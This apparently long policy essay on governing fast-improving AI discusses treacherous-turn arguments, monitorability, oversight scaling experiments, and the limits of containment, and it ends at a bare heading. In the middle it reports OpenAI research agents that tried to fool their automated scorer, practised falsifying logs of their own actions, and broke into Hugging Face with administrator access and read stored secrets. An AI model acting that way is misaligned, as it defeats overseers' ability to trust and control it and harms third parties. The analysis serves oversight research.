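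A model that can handle tasks seven times as long isn't seven times as dangerous, though. The danger might hardly change for a year and then jump when models can finish a whole attack without help. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's records of how its staff use AI. The length of real research task that AI could complete there at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

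The figure of 2,800 also assumes that growth continues at the same rate for four years. Chips, electricity or good ideas could run short before then. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but had no confidence in that conclusion. The factor for a two-month delay is much more reliable, since it assumes only that the trend lasts two more months.

### Whether the first failure would be the last

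Delay matters more if people can't try again after a failure, and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* explains why they might not be able to. Suppose an AI system has goals its developers would reject. While the system is weak, showing those goals would lead the developers to retrain it or switch it off, so cooperating serves its goals better. Once it is strong enough that nobody can interfere, it no longer has a reason to cooperate. Bostrom calls this change a "treacherous turn". Monitoring before the turn would record good behaviour, and a smarter system would probably have a better record.

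A central argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, is that engineers can't learn from failure here as they usually do. They can practise only on AI systems too weak to take over, and their methods then have to work the first time on one that is strong enough. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on Earth but can't retrieve for repairs. If this argument is right, there would be almost no time to correct a failure, and a faster regulator would make no difference.

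Their argument holds only if the system has goals its developers didn't intend, it hides those goals for long enough, and nobody can stop it once it acts. The Hugging Face break-in is relevant to all three conditions.

The OpenAI case supports a mild form of the first premise. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for using unintended means to get around broken or missing tools, and the agents later did the same on a much larger scale. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to get a passing score. That is far from seeking power, although they did gain a good deal of access to other people's computers in the process.

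These agents mostly didn't hide their plans from people, and wrote them out in reasoning that OpenAI could read. But many were interested in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small, successful tests of this. In every case the investigators saw, the agents said they aimed to deceive the automated scorer rather than a human. The same skills would help them deceive a human, so they seem to have lacked the motive for a treacherous turn more than the ability to begin one.

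OpenAI stopped the agents once it found out. By then, agents had gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, which, according to Axios, included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Agents that cared about staying hidden might have tried to interfere with that tool. Even so, getting into a company's network is much easier than permanently keeping every human out of it.

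The best reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that AI will probably improve gradually. Paul Christiano argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse. On this view, systems that are bad at deception will come before systems that are good at it, and people will catch some of the early ones. Developers can then study real failures, and potential victims can improve their defences, often with AI of their own, as Hugging Face did. A system that turned against people would also face other AI systems nearly as capable as itself.

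So far, events have supported the gradualists' expectation that warnings would come before a serious problem. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. In the weeks after the break-in, Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during testing.

But people can learn the wrong lesson from a warning. In early July, OpenAI treated the takeover of its internal service as a security fault, closed the particular holes the agents had used, and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents got out by another route. The people in charge of the response had missed the more useful lesson, which was that agents with impossible tasks were cooperating to get around their restrictions. If a lesson can fail to carry over within two days at the same company and with the same models, it may well fail to carry over to a superintelligence.

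An improving safety record may also mislead people, because repairs can either fix a problem or hide it. In a scenario from Bostrom, early AI systems have accidents and smarter ones have fewer, so people conclude that smarter systems are safer. Those who still worry look like cranks because their predictions keep failing, and then a system makes a "treacherous turn" against humans.

Control could also be lost gradually, without a sudden betrayal. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, Anthropic describes a future of recursive self-improvement in which rare faults compound from one generation to the next, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". There would then be many failures, and the last one that could be corrected might look much like those before it.

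How much the gradualist reply is worth therefore depends on how long people have between a clear warning and a failure that they can't undo. Suppose that the second requires systems k times as capable as the first, on some measure that doubles every D months. People then have

D × log₂(k) months

to act. If k is 100 and D is 4.2, they have about 28 months. At twice the pace they have 14. Nobody knows k, and capability may not be the kind of thing a single number can measure. The logarithm does limit the damage from a bad guess, though, since raising k from 100 to 1,000 only lengthens the 28 months to 42.

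Yudkowsky and Soares are probably too confident that humanity could not recover from the first serious failure, but the possibility is hard to dismiss. The gradualist answer works only if somebody acts on the warnings within a couple of years. OpenAI had its first warning in May but did not understand it until after an attack on another company.

### What people can take back

Whether people can undo a failure also depends on where the model is and who relies on it. A failure is easiest to undo when the model runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can stop it in minutes and a government can order the developer to do so. The US government did this in June, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

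Even this case is harder than it sounds. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work on the family of research models by 23 July, three days after it connected them to the attack. It then found another version and shut it down on 29 July. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has done. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model came across material the earlier attackers had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. After a more careful attack, investigators would have to search every system the agents had touched, without knowing whether they had found everything.

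Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them, and anyone with a copy can train away the model's safeguards. Governments then have to protect what the model could be used to attack, for example by getting software makers to fix the flaws it can find. A developer could help by offering the model only through its own servers for several months before publishing it. This would give defenders time to prepare, and the developer could still cancel publication if something went wrong.

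Fewer people hold stolen weights than published ones, but that helps only if somebody knows about the theft. A foreign intelligence service that stole a powerful model would have good reason to use it secretly. If criminals stole it, the police might recover their computers but be unable to prove that no other copy existed. The best remaining control is probably hardware, because running a very large model for many agents at once takes a lot of expensive chips, and cloud companies can watch for suspicious customers. A model that copied itself out of its developer's systems would pose the same problem, and it might also avoid the places where people were looking.

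When an economy depends deeply on a system, the off switch still works, but using it does enormous harm. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update to one of its products with a single bad file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Everyone agreed on what to do, and CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but many of the machines needed repair by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following five days.

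If AI systems ran payrolls, hospital schedules and power grids, a shutdown could kill people, and the workers who used to do those jobs might have retired or forgotten how. Officials would then hesitate to order a shutdown without overwhelming evidence, which would delay the decision. They could reduce the problem by requiring important services to maintain and practise a way of working without AI, or by limiting how many services rely on the same model. Companies have little reason to do this voluntarily, because keeping an unused backup seems wasteful.

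AI developers are becoming dependent in the same way. If the model that writes most of a company's code turned out to have a fault, the company's engineers would have to find and repair it either without their main tool or with the faulty model itself.

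## Whether overseers could still see and understand what the system does

Engineers can't repair a fault they haven't noticed, and a superintelligent system could make faults very hard to notice even if it hid nothing. Suppose a developer asks such a system to plan the training of its successor. The plan includes 3,000 experiments, and the developer logs every command. In experiment 1,412, the system changes the order in which the successor will see its training data and says this will make the successor more honest. That may be true, but the change could also make the successor loyal to the system that designed it. The reviewers can confirm that the code ran as logged and broke no rule, but none of them knows enough to tell which effect the change will have.

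### Recording, recognising and understanding

Overseers have to record what a system does, recognise harmful actions in the record, and understand the rest well enough to decide whether to allow it. A company can keep very good records and still be unable to do the other two.

Recording takes little effort because computers do it automatically. It can still go wrong, as when some of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in practised falsifying the records of their own actions. But keeping logs where agents can't alter them is a fairly ordinary security problem.

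Recognising harm is harder because somebody has to read the record and notice what is wrong. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion on one trader's unauthorised bets, after its controls had raised dozens of alerts that staff failed to pursue properly. OpenAI's records of the July break-in contained the agents' plans in readable English for days before the company realised whose agents they were. Reporting laws also depend on recognition, because a company won't report a harm that it has logged but not recognised.

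Software can recognise familiar kinds of harm, such as an agent reading passwords it doesn't need. Experiment 1,412 doesn't resemble any of these. To approve it, a reviewer would have to know why the change has the effect the system describes, what else it does, and whether a safer experiment would work as well. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives reasons to expect many such cases in AI research. An AI's mistakes may not resemble human ones, so a reviewer's experience may be a poor guide, and its solutions may rest on arguments people can't evaluate. Even if every result is correct, researchers could combine them into an overconfident conclusion that the system is safe.

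*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether people understand the research that AI produces. Its authors know of no work on how human oversight could keep up with the volume of code and experiments that automated research generates. They add that control techniques, which aim to stop an untrustworthy AI from doing damage, don't show when automated research has become too risky to continue. A comprehension audit might do so by showing a regulator that a company was approving work it couldn't follow, though it wouldn't help the reviewers understand that work.

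### Monitoring is getting harder

Monitorability is how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that many properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than it had anticipated. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's pre-release tests of frontier models that led to this finding.

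The trend is a problem for any law that relies on monitoring after release. A regulator who approves a company's monitoring system this year has little assurance that it will work on next year's model. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. An adaptive rule could partly address this by making developers measure, for each new model, how often their monitors catch planted misbehaviour. If the rate fell below a set level, the company would have to restrict what the model could do until it had a better monitor. This would work for as long as people could invent the examples and recognise them afterwards.

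### Guards and Houdinis

The institute compares one generation of models with the next. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how an overseer's chances of success fall as the system it oversees grows more capable than it is, which is closer to the problem of superintelligence. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something.

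They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points below the Houdini wins about one game in 11. Engels and colleagues rated each model separately as a Guard and as a Houdini, then plotted these ratings against the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They used the resulting lines to estimate what would happen when the Houdini was 400 points ahead of the Guard in general ability.

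| Game | What the players do | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers (Guards) try to identify one secret killer (Houdini) | 13.5% |
| Debate | Two Houdinis argue opposite sides of a question, and the Guard picks the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | The Houdini hides a flaw in a program, and the Guard inspects it | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard tries to stop it | 9.4% |

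Debate has by far the highest estimate, but it is close to the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin, so the Guard gains almost nothing from hearing the arguments at this gap. The estimates fall further as the gap widens.

The results for smaller gaps are more hopeful. An overseer nearly as capable as the system it watches may do reasonably well, because in every game except Backdoor Code, extra general ability helped the Guard more than the Houdini. For instance, cleverer judges got more answers right, while cleverer debaters were no better at misleading a judge. Even in Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis did better mainly because they more often produced a flaw that worked, not because they hid it better.

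The exact percentages don't deserve much trust. The strongest model in the experiments was only 274 points above the weakest, so the figures for 400 points are extrapolations. The Houdinis were following instructions to misbehave, and playing an escaping AI in a story is very different from escaping. Arena ratings partly measure which answers people like, and voters may be unable to tell a superhuman answer from a merely excellent one. Still, better experiments are unlikely to find that a wide gap makes oversight easy.

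### Trusting one AI to watch another

A wide gap between overseer and system could be split into several narrow ones. People would check a modest AI system thoroughly and then use it to oversee a somewhat stronger one. Once they trusted the stronger system, it would oversee the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. The percentages in the table already assume that the overseers use the best number of steps.

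Companies typically use one frontier AI agent to review the actions and reasoning of another, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). More elaborate schemes, such as debate, are still mostly research, and *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a frontier company using them in production.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* identifies the main gap, which is that nobody has verified the overseers' alignment. It suggests narrowing this gap by using overseers that are not agents with goals of their own. A system that only assesses proposed actions and blocks the dangerous ones would have fewer opportunities to cause trouble, and perhaps less reason to, but it would still have to recognise which actions are dangerous.

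A chain of overseers also accumulates errors, because every step has to succeed. If each step works 95% of the time and the failures are independent, ten steps all work only about 60% of the time. Engels and colleagues extend this to repeated rounds of oversight. If each round has a probability p of failing permanently, the chance that people are still in control drops to one half after

log(1/2) / log(1 − p)

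rounds. For p = 5% that is between 13 and 14 rounds. A company that brought out four new generations of AI a year would get through them in a little over three years. At p = 1% it would have about 17 years. Real steps aren't independent, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the links between them could make errors either compound or shrink.

Using several overseers should help, but only if they make different mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, which had a key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges favoured models that resembled them, even after the researchers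 allowed for differences in accuracy.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models grow more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern and finds especially similar errors in models that share a developer or basic design.

Suppose that 5% of harmful plans exploit a blind spot that every overseer shares, and that each overseer also misses 5% of the rest for reasons of its own. One overseer misses almost 10% of harmful plans. Three overseers together miss

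0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05³ ≈ 5.01%

and a thousand would still miss 5%. If the three had the same individual error rate but shared no blind spots, they would miss only about one plan in a thousand.

A regulator could therefore insist that a company's overseers come from different developers, or at least be trained very differently. Goel and colleagues offer some support for this, having found that a strong model learns more from a weak supervisor that differs from it. But companies will be reluctant to let a rival's model read their most secret research, and the trend towards similar mistakes suggests that even rivals' models will differ less than they seem to.

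The overseers may also depend on the systems they watch. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that certain models couldn't secretly cause severe harm inside the company. The reviewers warn that if AI systems help write the monitors and logging software that later oversee AI, the oversight is no longer an independent safeguard. AI already writes most of the code at some leading companies, so avoiding this would take deliberate effort.

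### Whether mathematics rules out a perfect check

Some computer scientists go further and argue that perfect oversight is impossible in principle. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that used it to predict the program's own behavior and then did the opposite.

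Now suppose that someone had a procedure that could decide, for every program, whether running it would harm people. Take any program T, which runs in isolation and so can't hurt anyone by itself, and write a new program with two instructions:

1. Run T.
2. When T has stopped, do something harmful.

The new program harms people only if T stops, because otherwise it never reaches the second instruction. A procedure that checks for harm would therefore also reveal whether T stops. Turing proved that no procedure can do that for every T, so no procedure can check every program for harm either. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that nobody could guarantee its containment.

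The proof is sound, but it establishes much less than the paper's title suggests. It applies equally to phone apps. In a 2016 draft, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, the researchers observed that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are safe for all practical purposes, though they doubted that the same confidence would be justified for superintelligence. They also accept that an approximate check could have an arbitrarily small error rate. The theorem doesn't rule out a procedure that is wrong once in a billion cases, which would be very useful to regulators.

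The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes a more basic objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The theorem is about a single procedure that works for all programs, but a regulator wants to know about one particular program. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Developers can also design a system not to run arbitrary programs, and write its code to be easier to verify.

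*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways a developer might build a safe AI system. Engineers could start with components they had proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserved the proof. If they couldn't analyse a model, they could pass its outputs through a judge that lets acceptable ones through and replaces the rest with a harmless default. The whole system is then safe by construction, provided that the model always finishes its calculation and the judge is always right.

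Agents complicate this because they take many actions, and a judge that approves each one separately doesn't assess their combined effect. Melo and colleagues would make the system stop after a limited number of steps. They recognise that the main difficulty is writing the judge. For experiment 1,412, the judge would have to predict how the change in training data would affect the successor, which the human reviewers couldn't work out.

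Alfonseca and colleagues also reply, fairly, to the optimists that formal verification, the mathematical checking of software, has worked for restricted problems such as train scheduling, while people want superintelligence for epidemics, poverty and climate change. A sensible compromise is to verify the parts around the model. Engineers could prove that an agent can reach the internet only through a particular gateway, or that the command to cut its power doesn't pass through any software it controls. A regulator could demand such proofs, and they would remain valid however clever the model became, as long as the hardware and people behaved as assumed in the proofs.

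### When the checks fail together

Proofs about gateways and power supplies don't show what entitles people to rely on a system whose reasoning they can't follow. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", meaning that those who govern and those they govern think in roughly similar ways and at roughly similar levels. Rost asks whether a superintelligent system with a limited public role, such as checking treaty compliance, could meet six requirements, assuming the system is at least trying to do its job.

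| Requirement | Question | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for decisions that bind them? | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest the system's power over them? | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does power stay at the lowest level of government that can use it effectively? | Structural failure that institutions might repair |
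| Institutional resilience | Can the rest of government carry on if the system fails? | Structural failure that institutions might repair |
| Accountability | Can someone demand explanations and impose consequences? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct the system or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |

The danger to subsidiarity is that legislatures keep handing new tasks to a system that does everything better than they do. Independent reviewers could enforce legal limits on its role. To make government more resilient, Rost suggests using several AI systems that check one another, so that it doesn't depend on just one. This protection depends on how much the systems differ, because systems with the same blind spots could all fail in the same crisis.

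Legitimacy is harder to repair because disclosure may not be enough. Rost distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from people from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. Judges in Wisconsin used sentencing software whose formula the vendor kept secret, but any competent statistician could have examined the formula if the vendor had been ordered to disclose it. Publishing every number inside a superintelligence, however, might not help anyone understand its decisions. Rost admits that if better tools made such reasoning understandable, the legitimacy failure would become a technical problem.

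The most useful part of the paper for regulators explains why separate safeguards might stop being independent of each other. A central bank may reveal little about its reasoning, but legislators can still question its governor and politicians can appoint someone else, so one weak check doesn't ruin the others. But all of these checks depend on someone outside the bank being able to judge its performance. If nobody outside a superintelligent system can judge its performance, the published reasons are unreadable, the hearing is a formality, and officials don't know when to dismiss it. Rost counts legitimacy, accountability and non-domination among the requirements that would weaken together for this reason.

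This applies to a company's product as well as to an AI with public authority. Audits, incident reports, embedded evaluators and lawsuits may amount to a single layer of protection if they all rely on experts who can't tell whether a given experiment was harmful.

Another analyst could reasonably reach different verdicts from Rost's. A companion paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), applies the same requirements to six existing arrangements, from sentencing software to AI companies' voluntary commitments, and calls for independent raters to test the results. Across the six, the requirements under the most consistent strain were legitimacy and non-domination. But the most capable AI in the sample also had some of the weakest rules, so Rost can't tell whether the capability gap or the weak rules caused the strain.

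The argument may also be circular. If legitimate government requires reasons that citizens can follow, a system that by definition thinks beyond them is bound to fail. Rost replies that not every institution fails the requirements, since central banks largely satisfy accountability. That shows the requirements can distinguish between human institutions, but the system's failure on legitimacy still follows almost directly from how the case is defined. The argument also won't persuade someone who thinks good results are enough to justify authority.

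### Governing experts without understanding them

People already live with a milder version of this problem. Few legislators could run a central bank's economic models, and few patients could judge a surgeon's technique. They look at results, ask other experts, and can go elsewhere. This practice fits the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority, in which an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. People can judge that from its record without understanding how it reaches its decisions. Rost regards this as the most promising route to legitimacy for an AI.

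The reply works well wherever people can recognise a good result. Even if no meteorologist understood a superintelligent weather forecaster's methods, the public would know within a few days whether to trust it. If a system designed a medicine, a clinical trial could show whether patients recovered, although it might miss an effect that took 20 years to appear.

It works badly where results come late, or where the system can influence how people measure them. Rost points out that a sufficiently capable system could anticipate how people will measure its success and influence those measures. Its actions might also change the world so much that nobody could say what would have happened without it. And a good record might only be good behaviour before a treacherous turn.

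Human experts are also easier to govern because other people are about as clever as they are. A patient who distrusts one surgeon can ask another, and a court can hear an opposing expert. Only another AI could give a second opinion on a superintelligent system's work, and it might share the first system's mistakes.

Governments regulate companies even though companies are harder to understand than surgeons. No single person understands everything a large bank does, but the people inside it work at human speed, disagree, leave and sometimes talk to journalists. The external review of DeepMind's safety case challenges the assumption that companies will oversee their AI systems at least as well as they oversee their employees. The reviewers think oversight of AI will probably be weaker, because people's capacity to review work is unlikely to grow with the amount the AI produces, and because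 people check less as they come to trust it.

The experience of governing experts therefore supports a narrower policy than its defenders usually have in mind. Governments could let a superintelligent system work fairly freely on problems where outsiders can check the answer soon enough to act on it, and demand an explanation people can follow on all other problems. Rost similarly suggests that such a system should have authority only where people can judge it by outcomes.

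Under that policy the developer couldn't run experiment 1,412 until its researchers could explain what the change would do to the successor, perhaps after trying it on much smaller models. This would give the company a good reason to build AI that explains itself well. It would also put the company at a disadvantage, because nobody could follow some of a superintelligent system's best plans, presumably, and a rival without the rule could use them.

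## Whether governments can act fast enough and independently enough

Adaptive regulation would need governments both to stop a dangerous system at short notice and to rewrite general rules as evidence comes in. So far they are much quicker at stopping systems. On 12 June 2026 the US government got two of the world's most capable AI models switched off in a single evening, but it has spent more than four years trying to settle which cyber incidents companies must report.

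### How Washington took a model offline

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, the company shared it only with selected partners because criminals could have used the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws.

President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with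 latest executive order* (2026), some people had pushed for a compulsory scheme, but David Sacks kept it voluntary and got the testing period shortened to 30 days.

A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from accessing either model. It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

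The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, some much weaker, and all eight wrote the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. The government has published no evidence for its side. According to an unnamed White House official quoted by Politico, the government turned to export controls only after hours of pleading with Anthropic to cooperate.

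The Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. Both models returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

OpenAI was treated less harshly. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and by 8 July the administration had cleared it for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, argues that OpenAI could hardly have treated the request as optional two weeks after what happened to Anthropic.

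### What the speed cost

Governments can act fast. CEPA, a think tank, says the shutdown came less than 24 hours after Amazon's complaint. OpenAI took nine days to work out that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, a government can decide and act within a day.

However, the order stopped Fable partly by accident, because it applied only to foreigners and Anthropic could not verify users' nationality. If it could have, Americans, including criminals, could have kept using the model, and Anthropic's American researchers could have kept using it internally. A government that wanted to stop a system from escaping or designing its successor would need a different power.

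The government may not even have had the legal authority for this order. Three days after it was issued, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the authority plausible. Bloomberg published the letter the next day, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds its reasoning novel and uncertain. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as exporting it, but only if the technology itself is released. Someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or code. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, to justify a ban on all foreigners. A company affected by the shutdown sued on 23 June.

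Nobody outside the government knew what standard Fable had failed, so they couldn't judge whether the decision was fair. Other developers learned little about which faults were serious enough to get a model withdrawn. The government also treated Anthropic inconsistently. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, while the Commerce Department kept an agreement with it to test its models before release.

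The voluntary framework could have cleared much of this up. The administration finalised it in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies have read it and open-source developers have largely been left out. In the autumn the administration refused to hand over key documents despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

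Conner accepts that the June order may have been legitimate and that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model. He objects to one person doing it in secret. In his hypothetical examples, a president gives his own party early access to a new model before an election, or holds back a company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family has invested. Under secret rules, the public would have trouble finding out if such abuses happened.

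The Atlantic Council proposes a fairer emergency power. Before suspending a widely used model, the government would have to produce a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and send it to Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence, and the company could appeal under published criteria. These are good rules for a case like Fable's, and would probably have prevented the shutdown, since nobody has shown that the Amazon technique hurt anyone. But requiring ongoing harm is wrong for the failures that matter most with superintelligence. If evaluators found a model copying its weights to an outside server, officials would have to wait until it did damage. The finding should also cover imminent, irreversible harm.

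### Why rules take longer than orders

The Commerce Department needed only to send one letter to one company, whereas a general rule needs definitions that work for thousands of organisations. Congress passed the cyber-incident reporting law in March 2022 without settling those definitions. It gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency two years to propose the details and another 18 months to finish them. The agency published its proposal in spring 2024 and estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations. Many of those organisations complained that the definitions were too broad. The agency missed its final deadline in autumn 2025, and the terms were still unsettled the following June.

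Europe had the opposite problem, with definitions in the statute but no technical standards to go with them. Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025, 15 months after the Act entered into force, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, mainly because the standards weren't ready. The proposal did not change the start dates for general-purpose models.

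Some of this delay is useful, because the complaints about the American definitions may have been right and a company can't sensibly comply with a standard that doesn't exist. But if adaptive regulation relies on rewriting general rules to keep up with AI, each important revision is likely to take years, unless the legislature has given an agency power to change a number or a definition by itself. In a crisis, governments will probably rely on orders to individual companies, as the US did in June. Good procedures for those orders are therefore more urgent than a perfect schedule for reviewing everything else.

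### Two institutes without powers

CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates frontier models, would be the obvious body to check a claim like Amazon's. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. One of the thresholds in Anthropic's proposed framework is $1 billion a year in AI research spending, a hundred times CAISI's budget. A bill in the House would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs about $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agrees that it needs more resources and says the experts it wants can easily earn more in the private sector.

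CAISI mattered little in June, and lack of money doesn't explain why. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the shutdown, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that its work had little influence on the decision. No one in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to it. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The next director resigned after a few months. By November the head of its parent institute was running it as well, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

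CAISI also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump signed an order in late September telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". For now the new term has the same legal definition as the old one, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Federal documents that use the new term may therefore be referring to existing AI systems, such as chatbots.

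Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget by the Associated Press's reckoning and almost six times by Transformer's, which also gives it more than three times the staff. It has no regulatory powers either, but its work is more visible. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic with its June models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. (CAISI may have reported some privately.)

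The British testers see these models only because companies, most of them American, choose to share them. Conner asks whether the secret US framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain could lose access to most of the models its institute was set up to examine, without having had a say in the decision.

### Capture

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. A few companies may gain or lose billions of dollars from a rule, while each member of the public has only a little at stake, so the companies attend every meeting. The regulator also depends on these companies for data and recruits, and its staff may hope to work for them later. Officials gradually come to share the industry's view of what is reasonable. The problem is worse when the same agency both promotes and polices an industry, which is largely why Congress broke up the Atomic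 Energy Commission in 1974 and gave nuclear safety to a separate agency.

AI testing already has some of these features. After the June shutdown, Anthropic promised to have its technical staff work alongside government evaluators, supply significant computing power for their tests, and contribute evaluations the government could use across the industry. CAISI could hardly pay for all that on $10 million a year, and it would be foolish to refuse the help. But testers who borrow a company's people, computers and tests will tend to look for problems the company has already thought of.

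Politicians and rival companies can capture a regulator too. Transformer describes the June decision as the outcome of a struggle for influence among people the president listens to, including Sacks, the Treasury secretary and several business leaders. The report that prompted it came from Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic but also sells its own AI models. There is no public evidence that Amazon acted in bad faith, but its motives would have mattered much less if the decision had rested on an independent tester's published findings.

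In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials into the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said coordination problems had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions are made. The move could well speed up the next decision, but critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings might be altered or muted to please the industry. Both could happen, because officials who work near the president are quicker to consult and easier to overrule.

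The best safeguard is probably to separate the safety review from the power to restrict a model. Under the Atlantic Council's proposal, CAISI would conduct the review, and the export-control bureau could restrict a model only on CAISI's written finding. A business leader who persuaded the president would still need the testers to agree. War on the Rocks likewise argues for creating both an evaluator and a narrow emergency power, so that the government has validated findings to act on and doesn't resort to unsuitable tools. Rules on conflicts of interest and published methods, which OpenAI's blueprint lacked, would also help. So would a second opinion from the British institute, since an American company or president would find it hard to pressure both bodies.

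None of this works if companies can refuse evaluators access. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information voluntarily once it can be used against them, so it doesn't want reviews to depend on voluntary disclosure. Evaluators would need a legal right of access, which neither institute has.

### What Washington and London would allow

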